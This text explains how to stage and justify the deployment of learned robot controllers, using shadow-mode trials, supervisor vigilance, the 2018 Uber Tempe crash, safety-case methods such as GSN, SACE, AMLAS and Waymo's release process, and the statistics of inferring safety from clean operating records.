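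The public trials exposed further problems. In a Munich park, the robot left litter behind because it kept steering around people. A sweeping robot removed all ten coffee spills in a cordoned-off part of a station underpass, but in the later public trial it spread the coffee across the floor. The team did not repeat the safety tests in public because it considered the robots unchanged, but the surroundings had changed and the team had not systematically recorded the software versions. With only one or two scored runs per robot in each setting, the trials show which problems can occur but not how often.

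### What shadow mode leaves out

In shadow mode, the learned controller runs on live sensor data while something else drives the robot. For example, a person could drive a warehouse robot by remote control for a month while the network computes commands that the robot never carries out. Engineers would then look for moments when the network's commands differed from the driver's, especially when the driver braked and the network would not have. They could also count false alarms without disturbing anyone, because the robot would not actually make the needless stops.

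The log becomes hard to interpret once the driver and the network disagree. Suppose the driver slows down for a worker with a ladder, and the worker crosses the aisle, but the network would have continued at 0.8 metres per second. The log records the worker's reaction to a slowing robot, so nobody can tell whether the worker would have waited, frozen or crossed anyway if the robot had kept coming.

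The same problem arises when the network is more cautious than the driver. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* describes passers-by who were startled and took evasive action when a robot stopped abruptly. If the network would have stopped abruptly but the driver did not, engineers cannot observe how people in the aisle would have reacted. They can replay the moment in simulation, but they have to make up the person's reaction.

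Shadow mode also hides errors that build up, because the driver keeps the robot in the middle of the aisle and the network never has to recover from its own small steering mistakes. A good shadow record is therefore a reason to begin supervised operation, but not to skip it.

### Supervisors get tired and need time to react

Supervised operation is the first test in which people react to the network's own actions, and its safety depends partly on the supervisor. The owner should therefore test the supervisor like any other safety measure, by measuring how often and how quickly the supervisor intervenes when needed.

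People are poor at watching for rare events. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) defines vigilance decrement as a falling likelihood of noticing rare but relevant events as time on the task increases. Railways have tried to counter it with pedals that drivers must operate to show they are awake, but drivers can learn to do this automatically and keep doing it after their attention has lapsed. An attendant who holds down a switch all day could develop the same habit. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) notes that a hazard also demands intense concentration just after a long routine has caused the person to disengage.

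Takeover time is the time a supervisor needs to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. If the warehouse attendant takes 1.5 seconds to press the stop button, a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 0.45 metres before it starts braking, and one moving at 0.8 metres per second travels 1.2 metres. The attendant therefore offers much weaker protection in stage 4 of the warehouse plan than in stage 3, although the plan lists the same supervision for both. Taking over a car is harder, because the driver may have to steer as well as brake.

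### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was in control, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

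| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts that she will stay still or continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
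| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer away |

Uber's car hit the pedestrian at 63 kilometres per hour. It had detected her early enough to stop, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and could no longer predict her path. The software's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber had trained its operators for this hazard on a closed course with moving dummies. If Uber had also required the software to pass that scenario before driving on public roads, it might have found the problem on the course.

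The software's response to emergencies added to the danger. Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the software held back hard braking for one second, without alerting the operator. If braking within the software's limits still could not prevent the collision after that second, the software slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and their brake commands could conflict. Volvo, the car's maker, later simulated the crash with its own braking active, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 16 kilometres per hour in the other three.

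These decisions left the operator as the main protection. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. During the fatal trip, the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to start responding and still avoid the crash.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by the phone, failed to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and weak measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had removed the second person from its test cars about five months earlier, and supervisors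 rarely reviewed the video of operators.

Anyone planning a trial can learn more from Uber's failings than from the operator's, because lapses of attention are predictable. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. A supervisor may therefore become less reliable as the robot improves. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, installed cameras that alert operators who look away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

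The warehouse owner can measure attendants' attention by planting faults. At unannounced times, the owner could make the robot drift towards an empty shelf, with a separate limit to stop it before contact. If attendants catch 27 of 30 such faults in the first hour of a shift but only 18 of 30 in the fourth, the attendants need shorter shifts. Frequent planted faults also keep attendants alert, so the owner cannot assume they will perform as well once the planted faults stop.

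### Remote control and remote advice

A remote supervisor can help by steering the robot continuously or by giving it advice. Continuous steering requires a fast, unbroken link. If it takes half a second for an image to arrive and a command to return, a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second travels 0.4 metres in that time, on top of the distance it covers while the supervisor reacts. With remote advice, the supervisor answers a question, such as whether the robot may pass a fallen box on the left, and the robot must still avoid people itself. A slow answer therefore delays the robot but should not cause a collision.

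Remote advice works only if the robot detects that it needs help. Uber's software issued no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, so a remote adviser would have received any request too late to help. Developers should therefore test remote support by cutting the link, delaying the answers and checking whether the robot stops in situations it cannot handle.

Supervised trials should also test how many robots one person can support. Suppose each of the twelve warehouse robots asks for help every two hours, and each request takes three minutes. The supervisor is then busy for only 18 minutes an hour. But if glare from new lamps confuses all twelve robots at the same time, the last one waits 33 minutes before the supervisor gets to it. The supervisor cannot protect the people near every robot at once, so each robot must be able to wait without endangering anyone.

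### What a low intervention count means

Companies often count how many times a supervisor had to intervene. The result depends on how many difficult encounters the robot has, how often it handles them badly and how often the supervisor notices. If these are $n$ encounters per hour, a fraction $p$ mishandled and a fraction $q$ of those mistakes caught, the number of necessary interventions per hour is

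$$I = n\,p\,q$$

Three very different invented trials each produce 18 interventions in 100 hours:

| | Encounters per hour | Mishandled | Caught by supervisor | Mistakes missed in 100 hours | Mistakes in 100 busy hours (10 encounters each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good robot | 10 | 2% | 90% | 2 | 20 |
| Poor supervision | 10 | 6% | 30% | 42 | 60 |
| Easy conditions | 2 | 10% | 90% | 2 | 100 |

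An owner who looked only at the count might remove the attendant in all three cases. The robot from the easy trial would then make five times as many mistakes in a busy aisle as the good robot.

The owner can tell these explanations apart by recording every encounter, including those without an intervention, and by planting faults to estimate $q$. But if attendants notice planted faults more easily than real ones, the estimate will make the robot look better than it is. Engineers should also replay each intervention in simulation to judge whether it was necessary, since unnecessary interventions by a nervous attendant can make the robot look worse than it is.

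Attendants should not earn bonuses for a low count of interventions, because that encourages them to wait before intervening. Uber expected its operators to take over only when a collision was imminent, and asked them to mark afterwards whether the situation had been hazardous. Such labels are useful, but they depend on the judgement of the operator whose attention is in question and leave out anything the operator missed. Someone else should therefore review a random sample of the footage in which nobody intervened. If the reviewer finds mistakes, the owner should improve the supervision before using the count to judge the robot.

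## What must the safety case for one stage argue?

By the end of stage 1, the owner of the warehouse robot has simulation results, braking tests and logs from the fenced cell. These don't yet justify letting the robot out. Braking tests, for example, don't establish who might be standing in the aisle. The safety case has to explain how the evidence supports the decision to let the robot out. It covers one machine doing one job in one place, so the owner needs a new or revised case for every stage.

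### The parts of an argument

A safety case starts from a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the robot stops before it touches the attendant". The evidence is whatever a reviewer can inspect, such as a table of measured stopping distances. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here it has to cover detection as well as braking, since short stopping distances don't protect someone the scanner never detects. The context specifies what the claim applies to, including the aisle, the speed and the software version. An assumption is a statement the author relies on without supporting it.

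Engineers often draw these parts as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club publishes the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle holds a claim, a circle refers to a piece of evidence, and a parallelogram describes the reasoning that links a claim to the smaller claims beneath it. Context goes in a box with rounded ends, and assumptions go in ovals marked "A". Solid arrows lead from each claim to its support. The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself. A small hollow diamond marks a claim that the author has not yet developed.

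The diagram makes gaps easier to find. An assumption applies to everything beneath the claim it qualifies, so a reviewer can see how much of the case depends on that assumption. But SCSC warns that an argument can use the notation and still be false, and recommends that reviewers argue against it.

### Guidance for autonomous and learned systems

UL 4600 is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case built from claims and gives developers long lists of topics to consider. UL wrote these lists for cars and light vans, though many topics apply to other machines. The third edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Its scope statement, reproduced by ANSI, the American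 standards institute, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so a warehouse owner could work through every topic and still miss a hazard specific to narrow aisles.

The University of York's SACE method covers whole autonomous systems. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) splits the top claim in two. The developer must show that the machine is safe enough inside its operating domain and that it remains safe enough if it ends up outside. The method's eight stages cover the operating domain, hazardous scenarios, a concept of safe operation, safety requirements, design, failures the design could introduce, operation outside the domain, and verification. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage.

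Much of the work is describing the domain in enough detail. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, an office delivery robot's domain includes "doors", but a laser scanner may not detect a translucent door, so the description has to include the material. Too much detail creates more combinations than anyone can analyse. The developer must also define "sufficiently safe", and SACE does not cover safety management after deployment or the extra risks of several machines working together. The twelve robots in stage 5 of the warehouse plan would therefore need more than SACE.

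AMLAS, also from York, covers the learned component inside such a system. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Their example is a network that detects stop signs for an automated car. They use the car's speed and braking to derive a requirement that the network detect any stop sign on the route in 95% of camera frames within 80 metres. Developers then have to show that their training images are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The example's images contain too little heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic images of it.

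Such a requirement protects people only if the 95% applies to each sign separately. If developers average it over all signs, a network could pass while missing one sign in twenty every time.

AMLAS was designed for networks that learn from labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it to controllers trained by trial and error. They demonstrate it on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. A verification team writes its own test plan, which the developers don't see:

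| Requirement | Developers, 1,000 random starts | Verifiers, 500 random starts | Verifiers, 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise revisiting the training and test plans. Some of their evidence is also too weak for the claim it supports. The limit of 20 on time in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the table gives averages, and an average of 15.9 could include many missions above the limit. The 1,000 trials also don't establish the 60% success rate, because a vehicle with a long-run success rate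 of 58% could plausibly score 60.2%.

### The warehouse robot's case for leaving its fence

The top claim for stage 2 might read: "With software version 3.1, the robot is acceptably safe carrying empty boxes at up to 0.3 metres per second in aisle 4, with one trained attendant present." The owner has to define "acceptably safe" before looking at the results. Suppose it means that the chance of a contact harder than ISO's limits allow is below 1% over the 200 hours planned for the stage.

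The operating domain is a dry concrete aisle 2 metres wide, under normal lighting, with the usual plastic boxes and no other staff. The entry "shelves" is too vague by SACE's standard, because someone in the next aisle can reach through shelves that have open backs.

Hawkins and colleagues describe a hazardous scenario as a combination of a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision by the machine. For example, the robot is turning towards a shelf where the attendant is crouching to pick up a fallen box, and the network decides to continue. The attendant could also be hit in the open, struck by the arm, or caught when the robot restarts after a jam. Being pinned against a shelf is the most serious of these hazards, because the planned speed is well above the limit calculated earlier for a trapped forearm. Low speed alone therefore can't support the top claim, and the case also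 needs a working protective stop.

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects anyone in the robot's path | The scanner's certificate, and tests in the aisle with dummies standing, crouching, lying down and half hidden by a shelf | An arm reaching in above the scanner's beam |
| The robot stops before it touches the person detected | Stopping distances with worn brakes on the dirtiest floor, and the slowest reaction time on record | Oil or plastic film on the floor |
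| The network cannot cancel a stop or exceed the speed cap | Circuit drawings, and tests in which engineers send the worst commands they can devise | A later change that connects the network to the safety circuit |
| The network rarely makes the robot need a protective stop | Counts of stops per hour in trials with moving dummies | People don't move like dummies |

The safety case relies on a conventional scanner to detect people and takes no credit for the robot's learned vision. To take credit for the vision as well, the owner would need, under AMLAS, images of people crouching, carrying boxes and standing half hidden, and a detection requirement that holds for each person. That work isn't worth doing for one attendant in one aisle.

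The stopping claim depends on the separation distance calculated earlier. If tests in the aisle show a longer reaction time than the one used in that calculation, the owner has to enlarge the scanner's stopping zone.

The safety case depends little on the learned controller, except that the controller must not need the protective stop too often. If the whole chain, from detecting the attendant to braking, fails once in 10,000 uses and the robot needs a stop twice an hour, it would need 400 stops over 200 hours, with about a 4% chance that at least one fails. If every failure leads to a hard contact, that misses the 1% target. The owner could meet the target by keeping stops to fewer than one every two hours, for instance by having the attendant walk well behind the robot. The attendant's stop button should count only partly as a safeguard, because it uses the same brakes and the person pressing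 it is the one in danger.

The assumption most likely to fail is that nobody else enters the aisle. It holds only if busy people obey a sign, and every claim about the trained attendant depends on it. The owner can test it by closing the aisle for two weeks before the robot arrives and counting who walks through. If people do, the owner can fit a gate that stops the robot when it opens and put mesh behind the shelves. The case also has to cover what happens if someone gets in anyway. The robot should stop and stay still until the attendant restarts it with a key.

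The owner can reuse some of the case for the fenced cell, as long as the software has not changed:

| Part of the fenced case | Use in the aisle |
|---|---|
| Braking tests | Reuse. Full boxes at 1.5 metres per second are a harder test than empty ones at 0.3, but the aisle floor must grip as well as the cell floor |
| Gripping and carrying boxes | Reuse for the same type of box |
| Speed limiter | Reuse the design, and test it at the new setting |
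| Keeping people out of reach | Argue again, because the fence has gone |
| Scanner | Argue again, because nobody's safety depended on it inside the fence |
| Behaviour of the network near people | Start from nothing, because nobody was in the cell |

The reusable parts of the safety case mostly concern the machine, while the new parts concern people. An owner who judges progress by page count could think the case for the aisle stage is nearly finished when work on the hardest part has barely begun.

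### A floating robot on a nuclear site

Nuclear operators in Britain already write safety cases for their equipment. Anderson and Dennis wrote one for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023). They concentrate on the hazard of the robot hitting the pond wall or something stored in the water. They put the resulting radiation dose below 2 millisieverts, which is about what a person in Britain receives from natural sources in a year.

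Anderson and Dennis's simpler solution surrounds the robot with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, a switch cuts the power to the propellers. The safety case makes no safety claim about the robot's learned software. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that operators could use this method now. It is crude because it stops the robot even when the robot might have steered away. The case also needs a modest claim that the robot won't trigger the whiskers too often, because frequent use would wear out the parts and tempt operators to disable the whiskers. The warehouse case needs its limit on protective stops for similar reasons.

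The more ambitious solution lets the robot steer clear of obstacles. A learned image classifier and a conventional sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, both look for obstacles, and either can trigger a response. A separate program chooses the manoeuvre from written rules. Engineers can check these rules with a model checker, a tool that explores every state the program can reach. The safety claim relies on the conventional sensor and the rules because Anderson and Dennis considered it infeasible to base a safety claim on the classifier. In 2023 the tools for this solution were still academic software, unsuited to a nuclear site.

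British law also requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so the safety case has to compare the robot with the alternatives. The warehouse owner would first have to explain why the robot needs to work outside its fence.

The nuclear regulator and Sellafield, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, commented on the case. But the case has placeholders where a real robot's documents would go, and nobody has had to approve it. A pond is also an easier setting than an aisle because its layout is well known and nobody walks through it.

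### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities, so its safety argument must cover learned software. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that the older automotive standards are insufficient for highly automated cars. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* adds that the industry has not agreed on how to show that such a car is ready. Waymo reviews its readiness before major advances such as safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle types.

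Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria it applies. These fall into four groups according to the parts of the service they cover:

| What the criteria cover | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Driving behaviour | Avoiding collisions that other road users start; predicted collision rates; needless stops, slowing and stranded cars; obeying road rules; interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; situations likely to cause severe injury |
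| Design of the vehicle and its computers | Cybersecurity |
| Design and driving behaviour | Software faults, ranked by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Design, driving behaviour and daily operations | Hazard analysis; checking that requirements are met; tracking unresolved risks; monitoring cars in service |

Waymo compares its cars with people on two of these criteria. For collision avoidance, it simulates conflicts and compares the car with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger. For predicted collisions, it combines test results with past driving and compares the rate per million miles at each severity level with a human benchmark. Other criteria concern the engineering work, such as whether engineers have completed every planned hazard analysis.

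Each method's owner reports on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

Waymo judges the residual risk by weighing the twelve results together. The board doesn't combine them into a single number because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources. No criterion formally outranks the others, though a single event has blocked an entire deployment.

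The board can also approve a release with limits. It can exclude some conditions, such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and divide that mileage between cities. As an invented example, suppose the board predicts one serious crash per 10 million miles and allows 500,000 miles. The expected number of serious crashes is then 0.05, or 0.2 if the true rate is four times the prediction. The cap limits the harm from a wrong prediction while the company monitors how the release performs.

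Favarò and colleagues describe the questions Waymo asks but publish no targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict the company is. All three levels of decision-maker work for Waymo. Its crash record provides some check on the predictions, but only after the cars have exposed people on public roads to the risk.

### Bias, paperwork and self-assessment

Someone trying to show that a robot is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that GSN's tree of separate claims can encourage this confirmation bias. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, concede that her criticism may also apply to Waymo's case, although the company writes its arguments in tables. They add a column for the limits of each argument and another for counter-arguments, where the case's writers must describe alternatives and explain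 why they rejected them.

This helps, but an author can fill the column with alternatives that are easy to reject. The warehouse could set a tougher exercise by asking someone to write the strongest case that the robot will injure the attendant. The writer might soon notice that a person reaching down from a ladder could put an arm above the scanner's beam.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had led work on the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the case as a formality. A warehouse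 owner could make the same mistake after a robot has run for a thousand hours in a fenced cell without incident.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter, easily understood safety cases, written in-house rather than by contractors. In-house authors know the equipment best, but they have the most to lose from a bad result. Waymo tries to combine knowledge of the work with some distance from it. Favarò and colleagues explain that safety experts who did not develop the company's test methods write the case, the owners of those methods check that it describes them correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

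That is better than letting engineers assess their own work, but everyone still depends on the same employer. An outside assessor may be no better. QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod project, and Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to check the work properly. An assessor needs access to the raw evidence, enough time to read it and the freedom to refuse approval. For the warehouse, that could be an engineer from another company who receives the test logs and whose fee doesn't depend on the decision.

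Safety performance indicators measured in the field are probably the best protection against all these weaknesses, because they can disprove a claim no matter who wrote it. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. According to UL, the third edition of UL 4600 defines a preferred form more precisely. In the warehouse, one unauthorised person in the aisle would disprove the claim that the gate and mesh keep people out. More than one protective stop every two hours would disprove the claim that the network rarely needs them. These thresholds, like the conditions for withdrawal, should be written down before the stage begins.

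Indicators test only the claims that someone thought to make. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, it emerged that the system could correctly flag a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue. The designers had not identified this hazard, and its discovery led to a review of the hazard analysis. Attendants therefore need a simple way to report anything odd, even if it matches no indicator.

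### Do safety cases make machines safer?

Most of the evidence for these methods concerns whether engineers can use them. Paterson and colleagues report applications of AMLAS to sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. Their own case studies, still under way in 2025, examine whether the method is practical and produces a clear safety case, not whether fewer people get hurt. SCSC likewise argues that GSN helps people understand an argument and agree on it sooner. The simulated delivery vehicle is closer to a test of safety because the process exposed a weakness before anyone built the vehicle, although the targeted trials would have exposed it without a formal argument.

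Accident records rarely show whether safety cases reduce accidents, because safety cases are usually introduced alongside other reforms. After 167 people died in the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write safety cases and also moved enforcement to a different regulator. A later fall in accidents could be due to either change, or to better equipment.

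An owner can more easily check whether writing the safety case changed the plan. In the warehouse example, writing it added a gate switch and mesh behind the shelves, and changed where the attendant walks. If it had changed nothing, the owner would have good reason to ask another engineer to look for gaps in the case.

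## How much operating experience justifies the next stage?

The warehouse robot must complete 200 hours in its aisle without unintended contact before other staff may enter. If it does, the owner will want to know how likely a contact is in the next 200 hours, and in the thousands of hours after that. A clean log is much weaker evidence of safety than most people expect, because a fairly dangerous robot can go a long time without hurting anyone.

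### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that every hour carries the same probability $p$ of a contact, and that what happens in one hour has no effect on the others. The probability of $n$ clean hours in a row is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

Statisticians usually treat a value of $p$ as implausible if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-np}$ to 0.05 gives $np = \ln 20$, which is very close to 3, so the highest plausible rate is about

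$$p_{\max} = \frac{3}{n}$$

After 200 hours without touching anyone, the robot could still have a contact rate as high as once every 67 hours on average. After 1,000 such hours, the upper limit on the contact rate falls to once every 333 hours. At that rate, twelve robots each working 2,000 hours a year would touch people 72 times a year. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but we can't tell from the hours alone.

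A single contact raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, and a second raises it to $6.3/n$. In both cases, $n$ includes every hour since the trial began. If the owner restarts the count after each contact, even a robot with a high contact rate will eventually run for 200 hours without one.

The same arithmetic explains why the case for stage 2 relied on the scanner, the brakes and the low speed. The stage 2 limit of a 1% chance of a hard contact in 200 hours amounts to one hard contact in 20,000 hours. Showing that through operation alone would take 60,000 hours without a hard contact, or 30 years of single-shift operation. Showing performance level d, the default for industrial robots' safety functions, would take 3 million hours, or about 340 years of continuous operation.

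### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car kills no more often than that, its developer would need about $3 / (1.09 \times 10^{-8})$ miles without a death, which is 275 million. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The same calculation gives much smaller figures for more common events:

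| Event | Rate for human drivers, per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | About 9 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | About 4 weeks |

These are minimum distances, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. One death during the test would raise the first figure to about 435 million miles. If the death rate were the same as for human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. The test fleet would need 400 years to drive that far, and about 96 people would die.

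Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show that self-driving cars are safe by test-driving alone before selling them. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Driverless taxis have driven much further since, and the next section covers their crash record. But their calculation concerns average safety over unlimited driving. Someone deciding whether to allow another six months with 50 cars can instead estimate how likely those cars are to get through the six months without a serious crash, which is easier.

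### The odds of another clean stretch

Bayesian statistics answers that kind of question directly. It starts from a prior, a description of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. Suppose the owner has no idea how good the robot is and treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is a uniform prior. After $n$ clean trials, the probability that the next $m$ are also clean is

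$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

If each hour counts as a trial, then after 1,000 clean hours there is a 95% chance that the next 52 hours will also be clean, and a 91% chance that the next 100 will be. The chance of another 1,000 clean hours is 1,001 in 2,001, or about even. The odds stay about even at larger scales, such as a million clean hours followed by another million.

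A uniform prior is too pessimistic for most robots. It treats a robot that hits someone in nine hours out of ten as just as likely as one that hits someone in one hour out of ten, although engineers would have noticed the first during bench tests. The result still shows how little we can conclude from a clean record when we know nothing else about the robot.

### The 1993 results

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same even odds for software that runs continuously. They applied this result to airliners, for which regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Without other knowledge, engineers would have to observe a billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure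 to have even odds of another billion without one.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) gives the average time testers would wait to see one failure in software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They would wait more than a million years if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

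They also examined whether finding and fixing bugs would reach the required reliability sooner. They took test data from six programs, extended the trend of improvement, and estimated how long it would take to find the last bug that had to be fixed. Their estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because frequent bugs show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures 3.6 times longer. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and only another long run can show that it hasn't.

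A supplier's good record is limited evidence that its next product will meet the target. If all $n$ of its earlier products met the target, and an assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is 86% after five successes.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method then available, alone or in combination, could validate such reliability until the software had been in use for a very long time. They suggested arranging the software's surroundings so that it does not need to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for instance, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. The scanner and brakes provide the same kind of protection for the warehouse robot. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical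 testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Both papers concerned software that people wrote line by line, but their conclusion applies at least as strongly to a learned controller.

### Adding what is known beforehand

An owner usually has some evidence before the first hour of operation, such as circuit drawings, braking tests and simulation results. This evidence matters a lot. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running a million more without failure must have believed almost as much before testing began.

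A complete Bayesian prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify all those numbers from test reports, and a convenient choice can produce an overly optimistic result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method then finds the most pessimistic prediction consistent with them. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists beliefs the method can start from, including a stated confidence that the failure probability is below some bound, or that it is zero.

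A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the owner is confident, with probability $P$, that the robot's protective stop has no design fault that could lead to a hard contact. If it does have such a fault, nobody knows how often it would show itself. Let $x$ be the probability that a faulty robot gets through the first stage cleanly. It would get through two equally long stages with probability $x^2$. After one clean stage, the chance that the next is clean is therefore

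$$\frac{P + (1-P)x^2}{P + (1-P)x}$$

A very bad robot would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one is unlikely to fail soon. The worst case lies in between. Choosing the $x$ that makes the fraction smallest gives

$$\frac{2\sqrt{P}}{1+\sqrt{P}}$$

With $P$ at 80%, the chance of a clean second stage is at least 94%. The worst case is a faulty robot that had a 47% chance of surviving the first stage. With $P$ at 50%, the guaranteed minimum falls to 83%. With no prior confidence it falls to zero, below the even odds of the coin toss, because the method includes no assumptions the owner hasn't stated.

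Prior evidence also shortens the road test. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, report that the required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million if an assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the target. RAND's hypothetical fleet would still need about three years to drive that far, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence in a new driving system.

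### Letting the record set the size of the next stage

Bishop and colleagues use the method to decide how far a trial may expand. The operator picks an acceptable chance of a mishap in the next stage, and the calculation gives a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation that keeps the risk within that limit. The horizon grows as the robot operates without mishaps, and each new stage has to fit within it.

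The table gives the prior confidence $P$ that an operator needs for each length of the next stage, measured as a multiple of all the clean operation so far.

| Next stage compared with the record so far | For a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| Ten times as long | 86% | 93% | 99% |

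Suppose the warehouse owner requires a 95% chance of no hard contact in each stage and has 82% prior confidence in the protective stop. After 200 hours without hard contact, the next stage may last another 200. If there is still no hard contact, the following stage may last 400 hours, and the one after it 800. After the same first 200 hours, an owner with 50% prior confidence would have to stop for review after 40 more, while one with 92% could run for another 1,000. The stage 2 safety case sets a stricter limit, a 1% chance of hard contact, so the owner would need 96% prior confidence to run for another 200 hours.

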